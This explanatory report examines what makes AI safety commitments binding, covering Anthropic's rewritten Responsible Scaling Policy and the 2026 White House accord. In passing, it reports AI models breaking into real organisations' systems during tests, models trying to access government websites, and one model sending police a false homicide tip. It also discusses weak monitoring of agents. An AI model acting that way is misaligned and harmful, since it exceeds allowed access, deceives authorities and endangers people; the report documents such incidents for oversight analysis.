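# Decision rights, enforcement and liability: what makes AI safety commitments binding

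## What makes a safety commitment binding

AI safety commitments are public promises by the companies that build the most capable AI models about how they will test a model for dangerous abilities, guard it against theft and, in some cases, delay or withhold it. The White House obtained eight commitments from seven companies in July 2023, and nine more companies had signed by July 2024 (Wang, Huang and colleagues, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025). Anthropic and OpenAI also published safety frameworks in 2023, and more companies followed after an international summit in Seoul in 2024. A safety framework is a company's written policy on which model capabilities it treats as dangerous, such as help with making biological weapons, and what it will do when a model reaches them. California and the European Union have since passed laws that build on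 these frameworks, but most of the commitments began as voluntary, meaning that no law or contract obliged the company to keep them.

A voluntary commitment records what a company intends at the time of writing. It binds the company only when somebody else gains power over the decision. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) describes this difference in the English Crown's borrowing. The Stuart kings raised most of their loans under threat and repaid them unpredictably. The Crown borrowed £111,891 in 1604–05, nominally for one year, and still owed £20,363 of it in December 1609. After the revolution of 1688, the Crown could change its agreements only with the assent of Parliament, which represented the people who held the wealth. Government borrowing grew more than tenfold in nine years, which North and Weingast took as evidence that lenders now believed the promise to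 repay.

Reputation also matters in their account. A ruler who hopes to borrow again next year has a reason to repay this year. But a ruler who may lose the throne in a war cares much less about next year, so reputation gives the least incentive to repay when repaying is hardest. A company that is running out of money or falling behind a rival is in a similar position. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*, added that vetoes can make a government's promises more credible, but whether they do depends on the partisan interests in play. On that reasoning, a veto over an AI release adds little credibility if its holder profits from the release.

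### Four questions

*The Voluntary Brake*, a 2026 newsletter essay from The AI Monitor, uses four questions to distinguish intention from authority. The questions apply equally well to company policies and statutes.

1. Who receives the risk assessment?
2. Who can halt training or release?
3. What follows if the company proceeds anyway?
4. Which duties bind the company, and which are only public aspirations?

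*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a similar test from political theory. Accountability requires that outsiders can observe what an organisation does, that a competent body can make it justify itself, and that this body can impose consequences. Rost rates the US Food and Drug Administration's control of AI medical devices "strong" on this test. The agency reviews evidence before a device goes on sale, keeps a database of adverse events, and can recall a device or withdraw its authorisation. The rating is one analyst's judgment, but it illustrates what meeting all three conditions can involve.

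Company frameworks answer the questions only in part. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest 34%. Ten of the twelve companies did reasonably well at defining a procedure for deciding whether to go ahead with a model. But most frameworks left it unclear who has the final say or a veto, gave the chief executive wide discretion, and used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development. None promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without company interference. The scores cover only the written frameworks, and a company's practice may be better or worse.

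### Terms and legal forms

A decision right is recognised authority to make or block a decision, such as whether to release a model. A halt right is a decision right to stop training, internal use or release. Enforcement is action by someone with authority to compel compliance or punish a breach. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm caused or pay a penalty for a breach.

Decision rights, enforcement and liability can each exist without the others. A regulator may be able to fine a company but not to stop a release. A board committee may be able to stop a release but owe nothing to the people a model injures. An injured person may have a good claim for damages without having had a say in the release.

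Take a single promise: "We will not release this model until outside testers have finished their work." Its force depends on its legal form.

- **Company policy.** The company can rewrite the sentence alone, and outsiders generally have no right to insist on it.
- **Contract.** If the sentence stands in an agreement with a customer, the company needs the customer's consent to change it, and the customer can sue over a breach. The customer can also waive it, and people outside the contract usually cannot enforce it.
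- **Corporate charter.** A charter binds the directors, and changing it normally takes a shareholder vote. The charter of a public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company, names a public purpose that directors must weigh alongside profit. Weighing a purpose is a looser duty than obeying a rule about testers.
- **Statute.** Only the legislature can change the rule. A public authority can seek a fine or an injunction, which is a court order to do something or to stop doing it.
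- **Duty of care.** Here the company need not have promised anything. The law expects reasonable care of it, and a court decides, usually after someone has suffered harm, whether the company took that care.

Legislators can also combine companies' own commitments with legal penalties. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and fines them up to $1 million each time they violate it, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

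### Consent or payment

These forms reflect a choice that Calabresi and Melamed (1972) set out in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*. Once the law has decided which of two parties in a conflict holds an entitlement, it must decide how to protect it. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it at a price the holder accepts, so the holder has a veto. Under a liability rule, the other party may take or destroy the entitlement without the holder's consent if it pays a value set by a court or other public body. Under a rule of inalienability, the law forbids the transfer even when both sides want it.

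Their main example was a factory that pollutes its neighbour's air. If the neighbour can obtain an injunction, the factory needs his consent, and he can set the price or refuse. If he can claim only damages, the factory may keep polluting as long as it pays them, even if he would have asked for more.

A halt right follows the consent rule, so the company cannot proceed without the holder's consent, even if it offers to pay. Damages claims and fixed fines follow the pay rule, so a company willing to pay can proceed. It also matters whether the holder can give up the right. A customer can trade a contractual halt right for a discount, but a statute can prohibit such a trade.

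Pay rules are useful because a motorist cannot negotiate in advance with every pedestrian he might hit, and a law that required it would put an end to driving. Truth on the Market's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, a short modern commentary on the article, gives the usual rule of thumb that consent rules suit cases where value is hard to fix beforehand and bargaining is easy, while pay rules suit cases where value is clearer and bargaining is difficult. The release of a dangerous AI model fits neither description well. The people it might hurt are far too numerous to bargain with, which favours payment, but nobody can put a reliable figure on the harm beforehand, which favours consent. One solution is to give the veto to a body that acts for all of these people, such as a regulator, so that the company needs one consent instead of millions.

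A consent rule still needs a sanction behind it. Calabresi and Melamed argued that if the law charged a thief only the value of what he stole, any thief could turn a consent rule into a pay rule whenever he liked, so the law adds a further penalty to stop him. The same holds for halt rights. If a regulator orders a company to stop and the only penalty for defying the order is a modest fine, the company can in effect buy the right to proceed.

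*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure rival states about its use of advanced AI, makes a similar distinction. Some measures make an option more or less attractive, while "foreclosure guarantees" make it difficult or impossible to take.

### A worked example

Suppose a company would gain $200 million by releasing a model early, in breach of its safety duties, and faces a 20% chance of a fine. The expected cost of the fine is its size multiplied by its probability.

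| Fine | Expected cost at 20% | Expected net gain from early release |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $0.2 million | $199.8 million |
| $100 million | $20 million | $180 million |
| $1 billion | $200 million | zero |
| $2 billion | $400 million | a loss of $200 million |

If a company considers only expected profit, a fine deters it only when the fine exceeds $1 billion, which is the gain divided by the probability of being fined. Real companies also worry about their reputation, and some dislike risk, so a smaller fine may deter some of them. Even so, a $1 million fine is only a thousandth of that threshold.

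The probability of a penalty matters as much as its size. If a regulator received the company's risk assessments and so caught 80% of breaches, the threshold would fall to $250 million. If it caught only 20% and lost half its cases in court, the threshold would rise to $2 billion. Who sees the assessments therefore affects how well a given penalty deters breaches.

Economists usually base the fine on the harm rather than on the company's gain. In the basic model that Polinsky and Shavell (2008) describe in *Public Enforcement of Law*, the right fine equals the harm divided by the probability of detection. If the early release does $500 million of harm and the chance of detection is 20%, the fine should be $2.5 billion, and the company holds back. If the harm is $50 million, the fine should be $250 million, and the company releases the model and accepts an expected fine of $50 million. On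 this theory the company is right to release it, because its gain exceeds the harm. The fine is meant to make the company take harm to others into account, and it deliberately allows some breaches.

That reasoning fails when the harm exceeds the company's assets, because the company cannot pay for all of it. Polinsky and Shavell give this as one reason to penalise the dangerous act without waiting for the harm. Consider a release with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. A penalty that applies only after the disaster would have to be $100 billion, which might exceed the company's assets. A penalty for the release itself could be $1 billion, the expected damage, if detection were certain.

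When another party holds the right to halt a release, the company cannot lawfully release early without that party's consent. It therefore has no lawful early release to weigh against a fine, and the $200 million no longer enters its decision. The authority behind the right must be able to enforce a refusal, for instance through an injunction, or the company will go back to comparing gains with penalties.

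### The case for voluntary commitments

Voluntary commitments are still useful. A company can adopt one in weeks, while a statute may take years and may be a bad one if legislators write it before anyone understands the technology. *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, which Wildeford wrote in February 2025, gives the example of the US law on environmental review. The law was meant to protect the environment, but full reviews can take more than four or five years and have delayed clean energy projects. Voluntary practice lets companies find out what works before a legislature makes it compulsory. Wildeford cites aviation as a precedent, where airlines adopted technical standards through their own associations and regulators later built formal rules on them. Common practice in an industry can also influence what a court regards as reasonable care.

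Wang and colleagues add that voluntary measures let companies try different methods, pursue goals other than minimising legal risk, and use the same approach in countries with different laws. One company's promise also makes it harder for competitors to claim that the same step is impossible. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted the best practices from across the twelve frameworks would score 54%, three times the median.

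Wang and colleagues broke the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of the 16 signatories had met them. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. It does not prove a breach, and companies have security reasons to say little about how they guard their weights. But the commitments included no way to monitor compliance, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company that discloses nothing has complied.

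### When the promise becomes costly

The main objection to voluntary commitments is that companies drop them when they become hard to keep, which is also when the public most needs them. Google announced in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and withdrew the commitment in 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. Other retreats are harder to notice. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of the safety framework of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and found that "would" in February 2025 had become "may" by August, and that a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards had been removed. Some such edits may correct badly drafted promises, but outsiders cannot be sure unless the company publishes an explanation.

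Wildeford describes the pressure on AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma. They might all be better off if all were careful, but each gains by cutting corners while the others are careful, and each fears being the only careful one. Anthropic reasoned along these lines in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally. The argument has force against a promise that binds one company, but much less against a rule that binds every competitor at once, since such a rule removes the advantage of defecting.

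The AI Monitor acknowledges a problem with moving the right to halt outside the company. Regulators and auditors may not yet have the technical skill to hold full stopping power, and weak oversight can produce what the essay calls "paper safety". Test results for an AI model depend on how hard the testers try and on the software around the model, so a regulator that sees only the company's summary still relies on the company's judgment when it consents.

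## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: a pledge the company can rewrite

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its safety framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy is still voluntary, as Anthropic (2026) stated when it announced a full rewrite in February 2026. Anthropic issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026 without needing an outsider's consent for any of them.

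### What the pause pledge promised

Version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025, was the last to contain the original pledge. In it, Anthropic defined thresholds of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help people make biological weapons, and the safeguards that a model at each threshold would need. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before a model reached the threshold. The pledge applied regardless of what other companies did, and Anthropic describes it in the policy's record of changes as a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

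However, Anthropic both set the deadlines and judged its own compliance. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after the policy's three-month deadline. It considered the added risk minimal, and the next version of the policy allowed six months between rounds. Anthropic (2026) explained that it extended the interval because the shorter one produced rushed work, which may well be right. Outsiders would probably not have learned of the missed deadline if Anthropic had not disclosed it. In earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic also warned that it might give up key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones.

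On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but added that this was becoming harder to rule out and that it had to rely on more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of the policy, which dropped the unconditional pledge. This sequence does not prove that Anthropic rewrote the policy to avoid a pause. Whatever its motive, Anthropic needed only its own board's approval to make the change.

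### What replaced it

Version 3.0 separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations are strict. For instance, a developer whose models could automate AI research should make a strong argument that the models would not significantly help even malicious insiders, including the chief executive, cause a catastrophe. Anthropic endorses these standards in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, but declines to commit to them unilaterally.

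Anthropic itself promised two kinds of publication. The first is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals for security, safeguards and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). Anthropic calls these public goals on which it will grade itself, not hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal method that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was specific enough that Anthropic could clearly have missed it, unlike many corporate targets, but Anthropic also ran the comparison that decided whether it had succeeded.

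Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that sets out what its models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe, what safeguards are in place, and why the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its case on sabotage by AI systems into eight claims, lists the limits of the analysis, and includes Claude's review of the assessment. This gives outside experts far more to dispute than a bare assurance would.

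Anthropic still promises to delay models, but only under certain conditions. The promises apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead.
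- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.
- If one competitor adopts a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

None of these promises requires a delay when several companies are equally advanced and one of them is careless, which is when competition most discourages caution. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, which leaves the choice with Anthropic.

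| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Anthropic pauses, whatever rivals do | Anthropic must delay only under set conditions about rivals | As in 3.0, with a note that Anthropic may pause in other cases |
| Main documents | Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports | Risk Reports and Roadmaps | Risk Reports and Roadmaps |
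| Who decides on training and release | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two, plus board and Trust if the case leans heavily on rivals' risks | As in 3.0 |
| Who amends the policy | Board, after consulting the Trust | Board, after consulting the Trust | Board, after consulting the Trust |
| Trust's power over outside review | None | None | Can request a review and must approve the reviewers |

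A model crosses the threshold for automated research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress reaches twice its earlier pace for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic warned prospective investors that it might be approaching this threshold. In a revised filing of 10 November it told them to treat the threshold as already met, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian report that relies on the technology site Gizmodo. The conditional promises may therefore apply now, but Anthropic decides whether its evidence about rivals is clear enough to trigger them.

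### Who decides and who can object

Anthropic's own specialists write the Risk Report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve the report and decide whether training and release go ahead. They send the report and their decision only afterward to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that can appoint four of the company's seven directors. At least 200 employees see the report unredacted, and the public gets a redacted version. Under the policy in force until July, Anthropic promised the full text to all staff with regular clearance.

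The policy requires both the board and the Trust to approve the report in one case, when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely because other companies' models create much of the same risk anyway. This comes close to a right to halt, since either body could refuse. But the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, and presumably decides whether the comparison with rivals matters enough to require approval. The board could also remove the requirement without the Trust's consent, since it only has to consult the Trust about amendments.

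Outside reviewers have a weaker position. Anthropic must commission an external review if the Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a highly capable model and contains redactions that would prevent readers from judging its conclusions. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and are asked to comment publicly within 30 days. By then management has normally made its decision. Risk Reports also follow their own schedule rather than that of model releases. When Anthropic concludes that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and its staff can keep using the model in the meantime.

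The Trust's greater power is to appoint directors, since a board majority can normally replace a chief executive. But according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), the seven co-founders and a majority of voting shareholders can together dissolve the Trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a fight over delaying a model, founders and employees could ally to neutralise the trustees' control rights. All seven founders would have to agree to dissolve the Trust, so a single dissenter could save it. However, each founder has held a stake worth more than $20 billion since the company listed its shares in November 2026. A long delay could reduce the value of that stake, so Stasavage's point about the interests of veto holders applies to the founders.

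Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California's SB 53, so the law's fines do less to enforce the Responsible Scaling Policy than they otherwise would. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports a complaint from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, that the separate framework contains no binding provisions on internal use of models.

### Can stopping alone make the world less safe?

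Anthropic's case for the rewrite starts from the prisoner's dilemma that Wildeford described. The company argues that if one developer pauses while others continue with weaker safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and promote the public good. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*).

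The argument is coherent, but it needs a strong assumption. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic's models carry a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year and that two less careful rivals carry 2% each, for a total of about 5%. If Anthropic stops and the rivals' risk stays the same, the total falls to about 4%. The pause backfires only if the rivals' combined risk rises by more than a quarter, to above 5%. That could happen if Anthropic's customers moved to the rivals and their spending funded faster development there, or if the rivals had been copying safety methods that only a leading company could produce.

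Anthropic has not estimated the size of this effect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes a "race to the top" in which good practice at one company leads others to adopt it, through competition for staff and customers. He argues that this works best for the leader but concedes in a note that it works to some extent for a company that is behind, which weakens the effect. A company that pauses can also keep studying the models it already has. Anthropic admits in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

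The blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic can reply that it had always reserved the right to revise the policy. That answers a charge of deceit better than the complaint about reliance, because someone who relied on the pledge when taking a job at Anthropic cannot easily undo that choice.

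Critics also doubt that conditional promises will ever constrain a company. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an essay by a software engineer, dismisses a June 2026 Anthropic pledge to slow down if every rival did the same, because at least one rival never would. The same objection applies to the policy's second condition, which a single careless competitor can prevent from being met. It has less force against the first, which binds Anthropic when it is alone in the lead, but a company that judges its own lead has a strong incentive to conclude that rivals are close behind.

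### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic slowed down several times in 2026 while its competitors continued. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei said the company held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic announced that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, in which models learn by trial and error, for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

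Anthropic next delayed the training of a new model, moving the start of pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, from November to January. Amodei said no incident prompted the decision, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*. Anthropic used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues and move staff into safety work. It also paused the general release of new frontier models and began a trial in which it waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to make later ones more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days.

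Anthropic presents all of these pauses as its own decisions. The policy leaves the choice to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and gives nobody outside the company a right to order or prolong a pause. Tech Trenches adds that outsiders never saw the original November date and cannot check when pretraining starts. Anthropic's stock-market prospectus provides a partial check, because it discloses a delay of more than a month and a false statement there carries legal risk. Investors might have a claim if the delay never happened, but they would have none merely because Anthropic ended it too early.

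These episodes support Anthropic's claim that it will sometimes hold back without a rule. They also weaken its reason for dropping the rule, because the company paused alone, kept its safety researchers working and then raised $81.3 billion from new shareholders. But the delays lasted only weeks or months and Anthropic began with a lead, so the episodes are poor evidence of what would happen if it stopped for a year. Amodei still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, mainly because authoritarian states might get ahead, but he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

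### Outside evaluators with inside access

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that companies must slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He proposed that they give independent experts, called embedded evaluators, roughly the same access as an employee, and he committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others followed. On 15 October the company gave this access to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it lets evaluators examine the evidence and publish their conclusions.

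Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems much like that of its own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and company practice, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may challenge those redactions publicly without revealing the redacted text. Evaluators on the lowest of three access tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish.

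METR's position is a clear improvement on the policy's external reviews. External reviewers see a finished report, while METR's staff can look for problems that the report left out. Within weeks, METR published a finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, which bears directly on the policy's threshold for automated research. But Anthropic chose METR, and METR cannot stop a training run. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* praises the commitment but argues that the restrictions on METR's access make it less "employee-like" than promised.

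Amodei does not claim that such arrangements are enough. In his November essay he called for a law letting public authorities block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed unacceptable risks, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports. Such a law would give an outside body the right to halt a model, which Anthropic's own policy does not.

### How other companies' frameworks compare

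Stelling and colleagues graded company frameworks, including OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in December 2025. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. Anthropic was graded on its policy before the rewrite, when the pause pledge was still in force.

The study scores companies' risk governance partly on whether each major risk has an owner, meaning a named person responsible for managing it, and whether a committee of senior managers meets regularly to deal with risks. It also scores go/no-go rules, which set out in advance how the company will decide whether to proceed with a model. Companies did better on those rules than on having someone independent to challenge decisions. Anthropic scored 75% on having an executive risk officer, for its Responsible Scaling Officer. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 scored 25% each, and the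 median was zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

| Area | Median score | Score if one company matched the best on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The gap between ordinary and best practice is widest in governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could close it by borrowing practices from banks or airlines, whereas some methods for analysing AI risk do not exist yet. The scores cover only what companies have written down, so an arrangement like Anthropic's, in which the risk officer shares the final decision with the chief executive, can score well even though the officer cannot overrule him.

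The benchmark behind the study also includes a commitment to pause if a company cannot achieve its own safeguards. Version 2.2 contained such a commitment, but version 3.0 made it depend on competitors. Two months before the rewrite, Stelling and colleagues had warned that standards could fall across the industry if companies measured their risk against one another's.

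## The White House accord of September 2026: a joint promise with no stated penalty

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being his administration's new term for AI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the signatories as the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. No signatory can reword the accord alone, the way Anthropic can rewrite its own policy. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, so any signatory can still ignore it.

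### The four layers

Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces most of the accord's 308-word text, which describes four "layers of controls and audits".

Under the first layer, a company should have "robust internal controls" that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Outsiders are more likely to notice a failure of this requirement than of any other part of the accord. It was a response to the break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models during tests that summer.

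The second layer is an internal team that checks whether the controls are "operating as intended" and whether the company fixes any faults. Such a team would be new to much of the industry, judging by the low marks Stelling and colleagues gave for internal audit. The third layer is an independent external auditor or evaluator who makes the same check. Finally, an independent board committee should receive reports from all these people and ensure that the company deals with the problems they find.

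"Operating as intended" is a low bar, because the company decides what it intended. If a company designs a monitoring system to read one in every thousand of its AI agents' actions, an auditor who confirms that it does so can report that it operates as intended, even though it misses almost every action. Financial auditors commonly ask whether a control is well designed as well as whether it works as designed. The accord clearly covers only the second question. The word "robust" might also cover the first, but the signatories neither defined it nor proposed a way to measure it, as the AI governance expert Luiza Jarovsky noted in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*.

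Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, says the companies also promised to embed outside experts who can blow the whistle. The four layers mention only "independent assessments". Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had separately promised embedded evaluators earlier in September.

### "Should" and "will"

The signatories introduce the four layers with "we believe each company should implement". In *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, published in Homeland Security News Wire, a former negotiator of US foreign-investment agreements objects that any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody can prove such a statement false. According to the essay, the companies use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly and establish standards and best practices.

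For example, "Each company should have an outside auditor" remains a sincere opinion even if no company has one, whereas "Google will appoint an outside auditor by 31 March" becomes false on 1 April if Google has not done so.

One other sentence, near the end, uses firmer language than "should". In it, the signatories call the controls and audits critical and add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". The commitment does not depend on a future law, since the sentence begins "Regardless of whether this is required". But it gives no date, so a company that has done nothing after a year can still say it is committed.

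### What the companies left out

The accord contains no penalty and names no agency to supervise compliance. The National Law Review adds that it sets no qualifications or standards of independence for auditors, so a company can choose and pay its own, and does not require anyone to publish the results. Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not explain what powers it would have. Representative Ro Khanna welcomed the outside auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*

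Banks face a more definite demand over the same technology. The European Central Bank, which supervises the largest eurozone banks, gave them until 31 October to show it how they would defend themselves against AI-driven attacks, PYMNTS reported.

The accord also sets no condition under which a company must stop. Suppose an auditor finds that a company's monitoring misses half of its agents' attempts to break into other systems. The board committee should ensure that the company fixes the fault, but the company could release the model first and repair the monitoring a month later. The critic Gary Marcus pointed out that the text does not mention slowing development, although Amodei had called for a slowdown two weeks before signing the accord.

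The accord has some value despite these gaps. The National Law Review regards it as a possible model for legislation, because a duty to have working controls and independent tests may stay relevant longer than detailed technical rules. The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps". If Congress did so, it would start from a structure that six large companies had publicly endorsed.

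### The test for foreign-investment agreements

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews foreign investments for national security risks and can negotiate conditions with the companies involved. By law, those conditions must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The former negotiator proposes the same test for the accord and concludes that the accord contains promising ideas but leaves others to create the conditions that would meet it.

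A condition is effective if obeying it would reduce the risk. The accord is partly effective, since a second team and an outside auditor are likely to find faults that the engineers missed. But a company could comply fully and still release a model with known faults.

The accord is only partly verifiable. Anyone could check whether a company has named an auditor and a board committee, but checking whether its controls are "robust" would require a standard to measure them against. Monitoring would have to continue after the signing, and the accord leaves it to people the company employs, hires or elects to its board. The text gives no one the power to compel a company to act.

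This clause, invented for illustration, would be more binding: "By 31 March 2027 the company will appoint an auditor approved by the Department of Commerce and will send the department every audit report within 30 days. It will not release a model while the latest report lists a serious fault in its controls against hacking. For each day of breach it will pay $10 million." The deadline and the reports let the department verify and monitor compliance, the second sentence makes release depend on the audit, and the third gives the department a penalty to enforce.

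Someone would still have to define a serious fault, because the industry has no agreed definition. A bad definition could block safe models or let dangerous ones through. The companies' promise to meet and write standards may therefore be more useful than it looks, although the companies have an interest in keeping the definition narrow.

### After the signing

The accord sets no deadlines and no duty to report, so outsiders have had little information to judge whether the companies are carrying it out. In October the administration had still not provided details on how the accord would work, according to KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*.

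Anthropic's decision to let METR's staff work inside the company is the clearest step towards the third layer, but Amodei had promised it before the signing, so the accord probably did not cause it.

Three researchers said that OpenAI had fired them, and wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". If their account is accurate, it matters for the second layer, because employees who fear dismissal are poorly placed to report faults. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told KSL that the accord was "no substitute for hard law" and that only weeks now separate one generation of models from the next. At that pace, a company audited once a year could release several models between audits.

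News also broke in October that Anthropic's models had tried to access government websites and that one had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, as Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports. The accord's first layer explicitly aims to prevent unintended access to technical systems, but the accord sets no consequence for failure.

### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

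President Biden obtained similar promises from companies in 2023. They agreed to red-team their models (attack them to look for dangerous behaviour), share information about risks, protect model weights, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on their models' abilities and limits, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change.

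The 2023 commitments had similar gaps. Fortune (2023) reported that some called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies had not explained how red-team results would affect the decision to release a model, or even whether senior staff had to see the results first. The 2026 accord partly addresses this by sending audit reports to a board committee, but it does not tie the reports to release decisions either.

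The first seven signatories limited several promises to models more powerful than anything then available, including competitors' models. A company that stayed slightly behind the leader might never have had a model those promises covered. When eight more companies joined in September 2023, the White House changed the limit to models more powerful than each company's own best existing model.

Ben Buchanan, who helped to write the 2023 pledge, told Sanger that the people who drafted it knew voluntary promises would not be enough, which is why Biden followed them with an executive order. Trump repealed the order on the first day of his second term, but the companies' promises remained in place. His administration cancelled a requirement that developers share safety test results with the government.

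In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Of the six companies in the 2026 accord, all but Nvidia were among them. The Seoul commitments came closer to a halt rule than either White House document. Each company promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. However, each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had reached them.

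| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16, the last in July 2024 | 16 | 6 |
| Public reporting | On abilities, limits and safety tests | On how the company carries out its commitments | None required |
| Internal oversight | Empowered trust and safety teams | Assigned roles and responsibilities | Checking team and independent board committee |
| Rule for stopping | None | Stop if risk stays above the company's own threshold | None |
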